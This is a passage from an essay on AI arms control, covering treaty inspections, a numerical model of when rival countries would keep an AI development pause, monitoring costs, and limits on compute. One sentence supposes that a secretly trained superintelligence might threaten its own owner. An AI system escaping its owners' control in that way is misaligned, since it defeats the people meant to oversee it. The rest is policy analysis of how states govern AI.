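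Each country could send its own inspectors, as the superpowers did for missiles, or they could rely on an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Rivals trust their own inspectors more, but suspect each other's inspectors of spying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that this suspicion is the main reason arms control is rare. Inspections, it argues, must reveal enough to prove that a country is complying, but not so much that they make the country easier to attack. Sometimes no level of inspection does both. Iraq had this problem in the 1990s, when UN inspectors searched for its banned weapons while the United States was still threatening to bomb it.

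Inspections to verify an AI treaty could create severe security risks. An inspector who learned where a data center gets its power and cooling would also know how to sabotage it. Many of the companies that run data centers also serve the military, so their computers may hold secrets unrelated to the treaty. A partial solution is to check the sensitive records with a machine that both sides have examined and that reveals only whether the records meet the rules. Both sides would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the machine.

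### Why a pause becomes harder to police

Inspections that work at the start of a pause may fail later. Gan's model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through fast following, which closes about 10.6% of the gap in capability every month and supplies 81% of its progress at first. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. It therefore needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the relation is:

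**Catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u**

Here u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, measured when the leader stops. When u is 3.9, the follower needs twice the length of the lead to catch up. A follower that copies nothing needs only the length of the lead.

Gan compares the chance of a global catastrophe under several policies, using the same 18-month takeoff as in Gan's other papers. The results depend heavily on when the danger ends. In the main version, the danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff, because that country can then protect everyone from the other's AI. In the alternative, it lasts until both countries have finished.

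| Policy | Danger ends when one country finishes | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader follows a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Leader spends 5% of compute on capabilities and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The risk ceiling works well in a country with no foreign rival, but it makes things worse between rival states. It slows the leader late in the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, and gives a less careful follower time to catch up.

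In this model, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, only slightly lower than the 29% when the leader pauses alone. The main benefit of an agreement is therefore that it allows a longer pause, since a leader that paused alone for more than 12 months would lose its lead.

The alternative version, in which the danger lasts until both countries finish, is a strong argument for sharing safety research. A 12-month pause by the leader alone still leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe, but the chance falls to 47% if the follower also adopts half of the leader's progress on safety.

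Gan then asks whether two countries would keep to a 36-month pause. In the main example, the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance that succeeds is worth 3.2 to the cheater. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the other country restarts and both end up in a race. When the chance of catching it in time is p, cheating is worth:

**1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p)**

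The expected value of cheating falls to 2.5, the value of keeping the agreement, when p, the chance of being caught, is about 32%. Inspectors do not have to catch every cheater, because a fairly small chance of losing the benefits of the pause is enough to deter cheating.

They do have to act before the follower catches up. If that takes w months, the monitoring needed for a 32% chance costs each country about:

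**10.3 / w**

The pause is worth 1.5 more than a race to each country, so neither will give up more than 1.5 for monitoring. The agreement works only while w is at least 6.9 months. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore has more chips and catches up sooner, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

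| Months into the pause | Months needed to catch up | Cost of monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

In this example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, whereas Plan A's pause would last 60 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. If the cheated country needed two months to restart its own program, the limit would fall to 10.9 months. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research would raise the limit to 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to both.

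In this model, growing compute shortens the time needed to catch up, so a freeze on new chips would stop that time from shrinking. This is a reason to combine a pause with a limit on total compute, as MIRI's draft does in effect by restricting large clusters.

Agreements are also harder between rivals with equal compute. A follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for an agreement at the original cost of monitoring. The current American advantage in chips may therefore make an agreement easier to police.

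The American lead also makes an agreement less attractive to China. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Xin Qiang of Fudan University objects to AI rules that lock in existing advantages, which a pause would do. If the leader expects 60% of the control over the outcome instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and the agreement lasts only 2.9 months. The United States could offer China more chips for signing, but those chips would help China catch up faster if it cheated. Guaranteeing China a share of the economic benefits would avoid that problem if China believed the promise.

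Gan chose the values in this example for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. If the chance of catching a cheater is 32%, cheating has a 68% chance of success, a risk many governments would refuse to accept. Reducing that risk to 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start, which would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

The example also assumes that briefly overtaking the leader is very valuable. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still completes the takeoff first. If only finishing first mattered, this kind of cheating would not be worthwhile. And if racing carries the full 80% risk of catastrophe, the threat to restart is not believable at first, because the cheated country would be safer if it stayed paused. In that case, the agreement can work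 only after about six months of safety research during the pause has made racing less dangerous.

### Is AI worse suited to arms control than earlier weapons?

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. A country that gave up chemical weapons still had other ways to defend itself and kept its chemical industry. Frontier AI has no obvious substitute, and the same models bring wealth and military power. Dasdan also argues that AI has lower barriers to entry and that compliance with limits on it is practically impossible to verify. He cites the war in Ukraine as evidence that competition overwhelms good intentions. Both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years while diplomats discussed limits on weapons.

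Fujimoto and Benz add that AI may change completely while diplomats negotiate. They suspect it is too early for formal arms control. In the meantime, they favor confidence-building measures, which make each side's activities more visible without limiting them.

The drone example is weaker than it looks because Ukraine and Russia are at war, and Ukraine is fighting for its survival, while the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in peacetime. Reaching the frontier of AI is also expensive for now, and nearly all the companies near it are in two countries. As Gan notes, rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them and they share a large danger. A pause would also let both countries keep using their existing models, so they would give up much less than if they abandoned AI altogether.

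Unlike a hidden nuclear warhead, a secretly trained superintelligence might threaten its owner. This favors arms control, because a government that took loss of control seriously would have a selfish reason to keep the agreement even if it could cheat undetected. A government that dismissed the danger would lack that reason, so the warnings in Qiushi are more relevant to a future treaty than the insults in the Global Times.

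The strongest objection to limits on compute is that better methods will make them obsolete. Rendall and colleagues expect that actors will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If new methods cut the compute needed to reach a given ability to a third every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in just over four years. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limit or restrict research into better methods, which inspectors would find hard to detect. Limits on compute can therefore delay superintelligence for some years but probably can't prevent it permanently.

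While the two countries wait for better conditions, the number of chips that inspectors must find grows every year. If China catches up in compute, each side will also have less time to respond to cheating. Inspection tools that both sides trust do not exist yet, but neither country has to slow down first to build them. The two governments could test such tools on a few civilian data centers now, before they agree on any limit.
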